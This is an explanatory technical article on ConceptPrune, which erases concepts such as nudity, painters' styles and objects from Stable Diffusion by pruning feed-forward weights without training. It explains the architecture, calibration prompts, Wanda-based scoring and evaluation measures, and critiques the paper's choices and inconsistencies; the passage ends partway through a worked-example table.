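# Removing concepts from diffusion models by pruning concept-selective neurons, without training

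## How an image generator works and what erasing a concept from it means

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a kind of object, or nudity. Most methods do this by training the generator further. A smaller group uses pruning, which means setting some of the network's weights to zero. These methods run the generator on prompts with and without the concept to find the weights most closely tied to it, then zero those weights. The main example is *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025), which reports erasing styles, objects and nudity from the generator Stable Diffusion by zeroing about 0.12% of its weights.

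### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model used in most of the pruning experiments, is a latent diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, which takes a lot of computation on full-size pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design that reduces this computation by doing all the denoising on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses the picture and the decoder rebuilds it. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and outputs four channels. A 512-by-512 colour picture, which is 786,432 numbers, therefore becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers.

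Training goes as follows. Take the latent of a real picture, add random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount set by a step number $t$, and ask the denoiser (in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a type of network called a U-Net) to predict the noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number and the caption $p$. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, p)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

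Generation runs the process in reverse. A fixed text encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word). The sampler starts with a latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in it, the sampler subtracts a portion, and the cycle repeats, 50 times in Chavhan and colleagues' experiments. The decoder then turns the final latent into a picture. In practice, the sampler usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This is called classifier-free guidance, and one family of erasure methods reverses it.

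Each denoising step works on the output of the previous one, so whatever the early steps put into the latent carries forward. All the steps use the same weights, so deleting a weight because of its role in an early step also removes it from later steps.

### Inside one transformer block

The U-Net alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. Inside a transformer block, the image is a list of vectors, one for each grid position, and three layers act on that list in turn.

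Self-attention mixes information between positions, which helps keep the left half of a face consistent with the right half. Cross-attention mixes in the prompt. It computes a query $Q$ from each image position, and a key $K$ and a value $V$ from each text token:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(p), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(p), \quad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

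Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the image representation inside the U-Net, $\tau(p)$ is the output of the text encoder, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each image position receives a weighted average of the value vectors, with most weight on the tokens whose keys match its query. The prompt enters the denoiser only through this step. Because $K$ and $V$ depend on the text alone, they are the same for a given prompt at every denoising step and for every starting noise. We can therefore calculate in advance what $W_K$ and $W_V$ do to the word "parachute", which makes these matrices convenient to edit by formula.

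The feed-forward layer, which ConceptPrune edits, treats each position separately. In shorthand:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad \text{output} = W_2 h$$

The first matrix expands the vector $z$, the function $\sigma$ makes the result non-linear, and the second matrix brings it back to its original length. Each coordinate of $h$ is a hidden neuron. The shorthand conceals a detail about $\sigma$, which is a gated activation called GEGLU, from Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Under GEGLU the first matrix really produces two vectors, $a$ and $b$, and hidden neuron $j$ is the product

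$$h_j = \text{GELU}(a_j) \cdot b_j$$

GELU's output is close to zero when its input is well below zero, and close to the input when the input is well above zero. So $a_j$ acts as a gate on $b_j$, and a hidden neuron's output can be near zero for one picture and large for another. This makes it reasonable to look for neurons that respond to a particular concept.

Coordinate $i$ of the output is the sum over $j$ of $W_2[i,j]\,h_j$. A column of $W_2$ therefore holds all the links leaving one hidden neuron, and a row holds all the links arriving at one output. Zeroing a whole column silences a hidden neuron. Zeroing a single entry cuts one link and leaves the neuron's other links alone. ConceptPrune cuts single entries, though Chavhan and colleagues call the selected entries "skilled neurons", a name that invites confusion. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these feed-forward layers, and by their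 account each sits after the cross-attention in its block, so the vectors reaching it already carry information from the prompt. (Rombach and colleagues list the feed-forward layer between the two attention layers in their original design. Even in that order, every block but the first would receive vectors already mixed with the prompt.)

### Why erase after training

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that the training set contains adult material and that the model is not fit for product use without further safety mechanisms. It also notes that the model has memorised some images that appear many times in the data. Artists also complain that the model can imitate their styles on request.

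The obvious remedy is to clean the data and retrain the model, but training the version 1 models of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of GPU time, and developers would have to retrain whenever someone objected to another concept. The usual alternative is to filter the finished pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares each output with a fixed, hidden list of explicit concepts, so it doesn't block imitations of a living painter's style. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, object that users can get around such filters. Users of a web service have to trick the filter, but anyone who has downloaded the model can switch it off. For openly released weights, this seems to be the best argument for changing the network itself.

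Concept erasure is closely related to machine unlearning, and some writers treat it as a branch of unlearning. Xie and colleagues distinguish the two by their goals. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples, such as a person's photographs, as if the model had never seen them. The goal of erasure is to stop the model from drawing a concept, whichever examples it learned the concept from. An edit could therefore erase a concept without removing the influence of a person's photographs on the model's weights.

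### Three ways to change the network

*Gradient fine-tuning* continues training with a new objective. The standard example is ESD, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains the edited weights $\theta$ on the following loss, as set out in *FlowErase-RL* (2026):

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

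The term in square brackets is the direction in which the concept $c$ shifts the frozen model's prediction. Ordinary guidance adds more of that direction, whereas ESD subtracts it, with strength $\eta$, and trains the edited model to output the resulting prediction whenever the concept is in the prompt. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues trained the cross-attention layers for 1,000 iterations. For nudity, which can appear without any explicit word in the prompt, ESD trains the other layers. Some fine-tuning methods train the model to replace the concept with a substitute. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that pulls the erased concept towards a broader category.

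*Projection edits* replace the training loop with a formula. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for example, solves a least-squares problem for new key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. The new matrices map the erased concept's text vectors to a chosen substitute and keep the outputs for a list of other concepts roughly unchanged. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 gradient steps per erasure request for ESD and one closed-form update for UCE.

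*Pruning* sets selected weights to zero. ConceptPrune scores the weights of each $W_2$ by their size and by the activity that feeds them. It then prunes those that score high on prompts with the concept and higher than on matched prompts without it. The method doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of a Van Gogh, so the replacement depends on the remaining weights.

These families overlap. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MACE, which combines closed-form updates with fine-tuning, and SalUn, which locates the relevant weights and then trains only those. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) describes one method from each family side by side, namely ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune.

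All three methods assume that concepts occupy at least partly separate places inside the network, a property Xie and colleagues call disentanglement. Pruning arguably depends on this assumption most. Fine-tuning can adjust other weights to make up for a loss, and UCE's formula includes a term for the concepts to keep. Pruning deletes a weight for every concept that used it, and ConceptPrune protects other concepts only by comparing against matched prompts when it chooses what to delete.

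### What "training-free" leaves in

A training-free method uses forward passes and direct arithmetic on weights or activations, with no gradient updates. Both ConceptPrune and UCE fit this definition. Usage is inconsistent, however. Chavhan and colleagues mark UCE as training-free in their table of methods but count it among training-based approaches in the text beside it.

ConceptPrune is training-free, but it still needs data and tuning. Someone has to write two matching sets of calibration prompts, one with the concept (target prompts) and one without it (reference prompts), and the model has to do a full generation run for each prompt. The method also has two settings: the percentage of weights to consider in each row (the sparsity level $k$) and the number of early denoising steps to draw on (the step cut-off $\hat{t}$). Chavhan and colleagues chose $k$ by plotting erasure against retention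 over a range of values, and $\hat{t}$ by trying values from 1 to 15 and looking at the images. This search takes little compute and no backpropagation, but someone erasing a new concept may have to repeat it.

### Where the idea came from

The search for concept-responsive neurons began in language models. Chavhan and colleagues cite work from 2018 onwards by Dalvi, Durrani, Suau, Wang and others, who found that the activity of particular neurons in transformer feed-forward layers correlates with particular task labels, and that disturbing those neurons changes performance on the task. The second finding matters for erasure because a neuron might respond to a concept without affecting the output, and deleting such a neuron would not remove the concept.

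ConceptPrune also builds on pruning for compression, which makes a model smaller by deleting the weights that matter least. A method called Wanda made it possible to score the importance of weights in language models with little computation. Wei and colleagues (2024) then used pruning scores to locate the regions of a language model responsible for refusing harmful requests. ConceptPrune, which first appeared as a preprint in May 2024, applied this approach to image generators, deleting the highest-ranked weights instead of the lowest. Diffusion models added a complication that had not arisen in this form with language models, because the same weights act at every denoising step and may matter for the concept at some steps but not at others.

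### The measures, and what each can miss

An erasure experiment has to show that the target concept is gone and that preserved concepts (anything the model should still produce) are intact. Preserved concepts include neighbouring concepts, which resemble the erased one.

**Classifier accuracy** is used to measure the erasure of objects. The experimenter generates pictures of each class (500 per class in ConceptPrune) and runs an image classifier, ResNet-50, on them. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the classifier's top prediction is the class in the prompt. It should be low for the erased class and high for the preserved ones. However, a ruined picture of the erased class also counts as a successful erasure, and accuracy on the preserved classes depends on which classes are tested. ConceptPrune's ten classes come from ImageNette and include only one dog breed, the English springer,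 so erasing it could damage every other breed without changing the score. Interpreting either accuracy also requires the unedited model's accuracy for comparison, which ConceptPrune's main table of object results omits.

**Nudity-detector counts** come from running NudeNet on images generated from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts on inappropriate themes. The original model produces nudity for 796 of these prompts, and papers usually report the percentage by which an edit lowers that count. The detector's mistakes affect the count, which also falls if the edited model draws fewer people or draws them badly. It doesn't measure the other themes in I2P.

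**CLIP similarity** measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. A low score is good when the prompt names the erased concept; otherwise, a high score is good. Chavhan and colleagues' style prompts consist of a painting's title and the painter's name, so losing the painting's subject along with its style also lowers the score and counts as better erasure. They add a stricter score, sometimes labelled CLIP accuracy, which penalises the edited model when its picture matches the prompt better than the original model's picture did, though even a tiny drop in similarity is enough to pass.

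**FID**, the Fréchet inception distance, checks overall picture quality. It passes a large set of generated pictures and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network, summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. The usual test takes 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and on it Chavhan and colleagues give the unedited model an FID of 14.5 and a CLIP similarity of 31.3. FID never checks a picture against its own caption. And because it pools thousands of ordinary scenes, the loss of one painter or one breed of dog will hardly register.

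**Attack success rate** is the share of attempts in which an attack makes the edited model produce the erased concept, as judged by a classifier or detector. A white-box attack uses the model's weights, while a black-box attack needs no access to them. The rate depends on what counts as success. For styles, Chavhan and colleagues give one figure that requires the classifier to rank Van Gogh first and a looser one that requires him only in its top three. An attack can also raise its rate by fooling the detector without bringing back a recognisable picture of the concept, so Li and colleagues also check that the output still fits the prompt. Overestimating the model's resistance is more worrying for a defender. A low rate shows only that one attack, with one search budget, failed, so Li and colleagues define resistance by the most successful attack they try.

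## Choosing the prompts, the layer and the denoising steps to compare

Before ConceptPrune can score weights, someone has to write the two sets of calibration prompts, choose which weight matrices to search and decide which denoising steps to count. The scores depend on these choices, so a poor one can cause ConceptPrune to delete the wrong weights.

### Matched prompts

The target and reference prompts come in pairs that ideally differ only in the concept. To erase Van Gogh, Chavhan and colleagues pair "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" with "a cat", and do the same for 19 other everyday nouns, such as chair, wall and duck. A weight that helps to draw cats should be about equally active in both runs, so the comparison cancels it out and leaves the weights that respond to the extra words. The templates differ by type of concept:

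| Concept | Target prompt | Reference prompt | Words that fill the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter's style | a *thing* in the style of *painter* | a *thing* | 20 nouns |
| Nudity | a photo of a naked *person* | a photo of a *person* | a list of words for people |
| Eight of the ten objects | a *concept* in a *scene* | a *scene* | 12 scenes, such as garden, beach, table |
| Church, garbage truck | a *concept* near a *place* | a *place* | 9 places, such as park, street, statue |
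| Gender (male to female) | a photo of a *man* | a photo of a *woman* | 8 pairs, such as father and mother |

The method treats every difference between the target and reference prompts as part of the concept. If the reference for "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" were "a street", the weights used to draw cats would be more active for the target prompt, and pruning would damage cats as well as the Van Gogh style. The gender lists contain a mistake of this kind, because one of the eight "male" words is "person", so one in eight target prompts doesn't specify a man.

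The object templates have a bigger problem, because their reference prompts name only a scene. "An English springer in a garden" differs from "a garden" in specifying a breed, but also in including a dog, an animal and a foreground subject. Chavhan and colleagues noticed that erasing the English springer also removed a few related breeds. They describe this as interference with fine-grained classes and don't trace it to the prompts, but the template is a plausible cause. With "a dog in a garden" as the reference, the weights shared by all dogs would mostly cancel. However, too few weights might then stand out, and the pruned model might still draw something very close to a springer.

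The style template has a milder version of the same problem. "A cat" often produces something like a photograph, so comparing it with "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" picks up features of painting in general as well as Van Gogh's style. "A painting of a cat" would be a closer reference. The nudity template has the most closely matched prompts, since each pair differs by one word.

Chavhan and colleagues also fix the random seed, so that both prompts in a pair start from the same noise. With different seeds, the two cats would probably differ in pose, size and position, and those differences would affect the scores. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, found that different versions of Stable Diffusion produce visibly similar images from the same seed. This supports the practice only indirectly, because it compares models rather than prompts. Tinaz,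 Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, provide more direct evidence that the starting noise determines much of the image. They could predict the rough layout of the finished scene from the network's activations during the first step.

The first step is the only one at which the denoiser receives identical latents in both runs and only the text differs. By the tenth step, each run has updated its latents nine times. A neuron may then be more active in the target run because it responds to the prompt, or because the partly denoised image already looks different.

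### Which matrix to prune

ConceptPrune prunes $W_2$, the second matrix of each feed-forward layer. Chavhan and colleagues tested this choice with an ablation, which repeats a procedure with one component changed. They applied the same pruning instead to the first feed-forward matrix $W_1$, to the value matrices $W_V$ in cross-attention, and to the second feed-forward matrices inside the text encoder. The table gives their results for nudity and for three of the four objects they tried (the tench is a freshwater fish). The style column averages their figures for five painters, and lower values are better in that column.

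| Pruned matrix | Nudity, % reduction | Styles, CLIP similarity | Tench, accuracy erased / preserved | English springer, erased / preserved | Parachute, erased / preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_2$ | 94.1 | 26.9 | 0.0 / 90.1 | 0.0 / 93.7 | 6.9 / 72.8 |
| $W_1$ | 67.8 | 29.9 | 47.0 / 87.1 | 46.2 / 90.0 | 21.0 / 62.2 |
| $W_V$ | 46.2 | 29.4 | 21.2 / 73.4 | 32.8 / 89.2 | 32.0 / 69.2 |
| Text encoder | 9.1 | 31.1 | 39.0 / 89.2 | 1.0 / 42.3 | 38.0 / 47.8 |

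Pruning $W_2$ erases best for nudity, every object and four of the five painters. The exception is Salvador Dalí, where pruning $W_V$ lowered the similarity to 27.7, against 29.8 for $W_2$. Erased accuracy isn't enough on its own. In the springer column, pruning the text encoder removed the springer almost completely, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 42.3%. The style and nudity results include no such check on preserved concepts.

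Chavhan and colleagues also tried pruning the cross-attention keys, $W_K$, but this distorted objects and textures, so they didn't report erasure figures. The distortion makes sense, since damage to the keys can misdirect attention across the whole prompt.

The nudity scores for $W_V$ and the text encoder are probably low because both take only text as input, and many prompts that lead Stable Diffusion to produce nudity contain no explicit word. Weights that respond to "naked" in the calibration prompts may matter little for these prompts. $W_2$ acts on the image as it forms, so it can respond to nudity regardless of how the prompt is worded.

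Chavhan and colleagues offer activation histograms as their own explanation. For each type of matrix, they measured how strongly each input neuron fired on the target prompts and on the reference prompts, averaged over the denoising steps. They kept the top 1% of neurons and plotted the two distributions. They found a clear separation between the means for $W_2$, but not for the other matrices.

The separation matters because a weight's importance score combines its size with the activity that feeds it. The weight is the same for both prompt sets, so any difference between its target and reference scores comes from the input. If a matrix receives about the same amount of activity with and without Van Gogh in the prompt, the method can't tell which weights to prune. The inputs to $W_2$ are the hidden neurons after the GEGLU gate has filtered them, while the inputs to $W_1$ come before the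 gate.

The histograms are limited evidence because they average over all the denoising steps, while the method uses only the early ones. They also show that the neurons respond to the concept, but not that the picture depends on them. The ablation is better evidence because it shows what happens to the picture when the weights are deleted.

But the ablation favors $W_2$. For styles and nudity, every matrix had the same sparsity level, 2%, which Chavhan and colleagues selected using $W_2$; another level might have suited $W_V$ better. $W_2$ also gains more from combining masks across steps. Its inputs change as the image is denoised, so each step can add weights to the mask. The inputs to $W_V$ and to the text encoder are the same at every step, so for those matrices the combined mask is no larger than the mask from the first step.

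Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Chavhan and colleagues label the nudity comparison as 2% sparsity, but they list 1% for nudity in their settings, and the 94.1% is the same figure as in their main result. Most of the object figures for $W_2$ match their May 2024 preprint, but the French horn entry matches the preprint's figure for church, which looks like a copying error. In the published main results, rerun on Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy on preserved classes after erasing the springer is 80.1%, compared with 93.7% in the ablation.

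So differences of a few points in preserved accuracy between layers mean little. The differences in erasure are more reliable, because on tench every alternative to $W_2$ left at least 21% of the pictures recognisable, and only a very large bookkeeping error could reverse that.

### Why the early steps

Hidden neurons respond to the latent as well as the prompt, so a weight can qualify for deletion at one denoising step and not at the next. ConceptPrune makes a separate mask for each step and then combines the masks from the first $\hat{t}$ steps, deleting any weight that qualified at one or more of them. (The published formula actually runs over $\hat{t}+1$ steps, while the text speaks of the first $\hat{t}$.)

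Chavhan and colleagues chose early steps because, they argue, style, colour and the shapes of objects form early and persist in the finished picture. They cite two earlier papers for this, but neither supports it as clearly as they suggest.

The first is from *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2023), which is about pruning diffusion models to make them smaller. Fang and colleagues found that some steps deal with local features such as edges and colours, and others with content such as objects and shapes. The step number $t$ measures how much noise remains, so generation starts at a high $t$ and ends at zero. Fang and colleagues write that "early" steps handle edges and colours, meaning steps near $t=0$, which the sampler runs last. Chavhan and colleagues read the finding backwards because they take "early" to mean the steps that run first.

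Read correctly, the finding supports using the sampler's first steps to erase objects, because those steps set the objects' shapes. If a painter's style is mostly colour and brushwork, the finding favours later steps for erasing styles. Fang and colleagues also leave out the noisiest steps when they score weights, although ConceptPrune relies on those steps. They leave them out because they score weights with gradients, which become uninformative when the latent is mostly noise. That reason doesn't apply to ConceptPrune, which uses no gradients.

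In the second paper, Georgiev and colleagues find out when a feature forms by stopping generation partway, finishing the picture many times with different random noise, and counting how many of the results contain the feature. The steps at which the count climbs fastest produce the feature. In a small model trained on tiny photographs, the likelihood of a horse rose steeply between about $t=650$ and $t=500$ on a scale that starts at 1,000. For Stable Diffusion 2, they analysed a picture of a woman on a chair beside a vase and compared alternatives such as a white or a dark blouse. Each feature usually settled within a short interval, and the timing varied between features.

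The first ten of 50 steps cover only a fifth of the process. The horse appeared later, but in a different model that takes no text prompt, so the exact timing doesn't transfer to Stable Diffusion. It matters more that features appear at different times, so a single cut-off is unlikely to be best for every concept.

Tinaz and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because they studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many components with only a few active at once, and then strengthened or weakened chosen components at the start, middle and end of generation. At the start, they could rearrange the composition. By the middle the composition was fixed, but they could still change the style. At the end they could alter only fine texture. This supports using the early steps for objects, and suggests that a search for style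 weights might work better if it included later steps. ConceptPrune may still find those weights, since a weight that carries Van Gogh's style in the middle steps may also be active in the first ten, and deleting it removes it from all 50.

### Choosing the cut-off by eye

The evidence on timing doesn't determine an exact value for $\hat{t}$, and Chavhan and colleagues chose one by trial. They pruned the model with every value from 1 to 15, generated images from two prompts, "A painting in the style of Van Gogh" and "A parachute in a park", and looked for the value at which the concept had disappeared from most of the images.

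When $\hat{t}$ was too small, the mask missed some of the weights that produce the concept, and the concept still appeared in the pictures. The content and quality of the pictures visibly declined once $\hat{t}$ went past 10, because each additional step can only add weights to the combined mask. Any added weights are then missing from every step of every picture, even when the prompt is unrelated to the concept.

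Chavhan and colleagues used $\hat{t}=10$ for all five painters and all ten objects, 9 for nudity and 20 for gender. The value for gender is outside the range they searched, and well past the point where they saw damage with Van Gogh and the parachute. They also used a higher sparsity level for gender, 5%. They reversed the gender of people in 87% of cases on average, but sometimes the person vanished from the picture. They connect such failures with professions that the model strongly associates with one gender, such as carpenter and secretary. Over-pruning could also be part of the cause.

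Judging by eye is a weak way to choose $\hat{t}$, since the whole edit depends on it. Chavhan and colleagues report no count of how many images lost the concept at each value and no measure of how much the other images degraded, so another observer might have stopped at 7 or at 12. They could have chosen $\hat{t}$ with the plot of erasure against retention that they used for the sparsity level. One of the two test prompts also fits the calibration template exactly, since "park" is on the list of scenes for the parachute. Their May 2024 preprint already lists the same cut-offs without describing the search, so the published images may illustrate an earlier decision. Still, the value chosen on one painter and one object served for four more painters and nine more objects without adjustment.

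### What the calibration costs

Chavhan and colleagues write that collecting the activations takes one forward pass per prompt. That is the cost at a single denoising step. With 20 pairs of prompts and 50 steps, the calibration takes

$$20 \times 2 \times 50 = 2{,}000$$

denoising steps, the same as drawing 40 pictures. Classifier-free guidance, if it is on, doubles that to 4,000 evaluations of the denoiser. Objects are cheaper: 12 scenes make 24 prompts and 1,200 steps. And since the masks use only the early steps, someone who already knew that $\hat{t}$ would be 10 could stop each run there and get by with 400 steps, or 800 evaluations with guidance.

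Fine-tuning takes far more computation than calibration. ESD generates its own training samples, so each of its 1,000 iterations starts by running the model from pure noise to a randomly chosen denoising step. If a full run has 50 steps, that averages about 25 forward passes per iteration. The loss then needs three more predictions and a backward pass, which typically takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The total is roughly 30,000 forward passes, and more with guidance, compared with 4,000 for a full calibration with guidance. ConceptPrune also doesn't need the memory for a backward pass or a choice of learning rate.

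Trying another cut-off adds little work to the calibration. In the code that Chavhan and colleagues released, one command finds the weights and another combines them over a chosen number of steps, so it seems possible to test a new $\hat{t}$ without running the prompts again. Checking the result takes far more computation. A full object evaluation, with 500 pictures for each of ten classes, takes 5,000 pictures, and repeating it for all 15 values of $\hat{t}$ would take 75,000, compared with 40 for a style calibration. Looking at a handful of images is much quicker, which may be why they chose the cut-off that way.

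## Scoring the weights and deleting the ones tied to the concept

The calibration runs measure how active each hidden neuron is at each denoising step, separately for the target prompts and the reference prompts. ConceptPrune combines these two measurements with the weights in $W_2$ to decide which weights to delete.

### The Wanda score

ConceptPrune borrows its scoring rule from Wanda (from "weights and activations"). *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda to compress language models without retraining them. The older approach, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero, which can remove weights that matter. For example, suppose an output has two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $w_1$ is closer to zero than $w_2$. Magnitude pruning deletes $w_1$. But if $x_1$ is usually much larger than $x_2$, then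 $w_1x_1$ may make up most of the output, and deleting $w_2$ would do less harm. Large language models have this problem because a few coordinates of their activation vectors are about 100 times larger than the rest.

Wanda therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input. Let $X$ be a matrix of calibration activations with one row per token and one column per input. The score of the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

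$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2, \qquad \|X_j\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_n X_{nj}^2}$$

The score $|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$ measures how much output $i$ would change if $W_{ij}$ were the only weight deleted. The output is a sum of terms $W_{ij}X_j$, one for each input, and setting $W_{ij}$ to zero removes one of them. The score is the L2 norm of that removed term over all the calibration tokens.

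The Wanda score ignores that removing many weights at once can make their effects add up or cancel. Sun and colleagues show that Wanda simplifies an earlier method, SparseGPT, which accounts for correlations between inputs but has to invert a large matrix to do so. Dropping the correlations turns SparseGPT's score into the square of Wanda's, which ranks the weights in the same order.

Wanda compresses a model by deleting the lowest-scoring weights in each row of a matrix, typically half the row. On the language model LLaMA-7B, this raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 5.68 to 7.26. Magnitude pruning at the same level raised it to 17.29.

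Pruning for compression deletes the lowest-scoring weights because the model's output should stay the same. ConceptPrune deletes high-scoring weights instead, because it aims to change the output, but only when the concept would have appeared. A weight that scores high on the target prompts may matter just as much for other pictures, so ConceptPrune adds a comparison with the reference prompts.

### The procedure

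ConceptPrune carries out the following steps for each of the 16 $W_2$ matrices.

1. At denoising step $t$, collect the hidden-neuron activations for all the target prompts in a matrix $H^*_t$, with one row for every image position in every prompt. Do the same for the reference prompts to get $H_t$.
2. Give every weight a target score and a reference score:
$$S^*_t[i,j] = |W_2[i,j]| \cdot \|H^*_t[:,j]\|_2, \qquad S_t[i,j] = |W_2[i,j]| \cdot \|H_t[:,j]\|_2$$
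3. Apply a ranking test. In each row, select the $k$% of weights with the highest target scores.
4. Apply a comparison test. Of those weights, keep only the ones whose target score is higher than their reference score. Mark them with a one in the mask $M_t$ and put zeros everywhere else.
5. Combine the masks from the first $\hat{t}$ steps, so that a weight marked at any of them has a one in the combined mask $M$.
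6. Set the marked weights to zero:
$$\hat{W}_2[i,j] = W_2[i,j]\,(1 - M[i,j])$$

Chavhan and colleagues define a skilled neuron at step $t$ as a weight that passes both tests at that step. The rest of the network keeps its original weights.

The norms in step 2 discard the location and sign of a neuron's activations. The U-Net's largest image grid has 64 by 64 positions, so with 20 prompts each norm at that resolution summarises 81,920 activations. For a single picture, a hidden neuron with an activation of 1 at all 4,096 positions has a norm of 64, and so does one with an activation of 64 at one position and zero elsewhere. The score therefore can't distinguish a neuron that responds to brushwork across the whole canvas from one that responds strongly to a small object. Hidden neurons can also have negative values, and one with an activation of 3 on the reference prompts and −3 on the target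 prompts would get the same score on both, even though its effect on the output is reversed.

The norm also grows with the number of activations it is computed from, so the two prompt sets need to be the same size. Doubling the number of reference prompts would raise the reference norms by about 41%, and many weights tied to the concept would then fail the comparison.

The rule of ranking weights within each row also comes from Wanda, and the evidence for it concerns language models. On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.26 by ranking within rows and 7.95 by ranking across a whole layer. They found no similar advantage when they pruned image classifiers, and they advise caution in choosing how to group the weights. Chavhan and colleagues adopt the rule for image generators without comparing it with alternatives. Under this rule, ConceptPrune selects $k$% of the weights in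 every row, even when that row's output has little to do with the concept, and only the comparison test can then prevent those weights from being deleted.

Wanda prunes one layer, passes the calibration text through the pruned layer, and then scores the next one, so each layer's scores reflect the deletions before it. ConceptPrune appears instead to score all its layers on the intact model, because it combines the masks only after the calibration runs have finished. After pruning, later layers and later denoising steps receive different inputs from the ones used for scoring.

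### The comparison ignores the weight

Both scores in the comparison test contain the same factor, $|W_2[i,j]|$. As long as the weight isn't already zero, that factor cancels:

$$|W_2[i,j]|\cdot\|H^*_t[:,j]\|_2 > |W_2[i,j]|\cdot\|H_t[:,j]\|_2 \iff \|H^*_t[:,j]\|_2 > \|H_t[:,j]\|_2$$

The comparison test thus depends only on whether hidden neuron $j$ was more active on the target prompts than on the reference prompts. Because the result doesn't depend on the row number $i$, the weights leaving a hidden neuron all pass or all fail at a given step. The size of a weight matters only in the ranking test, which determines which of the neuron's weights ConceptPrune cuts.

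Sun and colleagues found the reverse of this cancellation. When they ranked weights that share an input, the activity was the same for all of them, so only the size of the weight affected the ranking. Magnitude pruning, SparseGPT's scoring rule and Wanda then selected the same weights, and all three gave a perplexity of 8.86.

The comparison test requires no minimum difference, so a hidden neuron with a norm of 100 on the target prompts and 99 on the reference prompts passes, as does one with norms of 100 and 5. If the concept had no effect on the hidden neurons and their activity varied at random between the two sets of prompts, about half would still pass.

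Combining the masks makes the test easier to pass, because a weight has to qualify at only one of the early steps. If the ten comparisons were independent coin tosses, 99.9% of hidden neurons would pass at least once. Successive steps are very similar, so the true figure must be lower, and a weight also has to rank in the top $k$% at the same step. But a hidden neuron that is slightly more active on the target prompts at one step and slightly less active at the other nine can still lose weights.

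ConceptPrune first ranks weights by their importance to the target pictures, not by how much that importance differs from the reference. A general-purpose neuron with large weights and norms of 100 on the target and 99 on the reference can rank near the top, while a neuron with norms of 5 and 0, which responds only to the concept, may never reach the top 2%. Ranking by the difference in scores would favour the second neuron but would also be more sensitive to noise in the calibration runs.

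Those runs use only 8 to 20 pairs of prompts for most concepts. Wanda works with very little data. Sun and colleagues normally used 128 passages of text, but a single passage still gave a perplexity of 7.66. That evidence applies only partly to ConceptPrune, because Wanda needs just a rough estimate of each norm, whereas the comparison test depends on the difference between two norms. When the two are close, a small error in either can reverse the result.

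Chavhan and colleagues offer some evidence that the direction of the comparison matters. They reversed the test, deleting weights whose reference score was higher than their target score. With Van Gogh as the concept, deleting the usual weights removed the style and left the object, while deleting those selected by the reversed test removed the object. This fits what the scores measure. If a weight passes the comparison test, deleting it alone changes the output of $W_2$ more on the target prompts than on the reference prompts, and the reverse holds if it fails.

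The evidence is a few example pictures, which don't show how often the separation is this clean or how much the comparison test contributes to the normal procedure. One could measure that contribution by deleting the entire top $k$% without the comparison and seeing how much more damage the preserved concepts suffer.

### One row worked by hand

In a small example, five hidden neurons feed a single output. Each calibration set has only one token, so each norm is the absolute value of one activation. Here $k$ is 60%, far above any value used in practice, so that it selects three of the five weights.

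| Hidden neuron | Weight | Target activation | Target score | Reference activation | Reference score | In the top 60%? | Higher on target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
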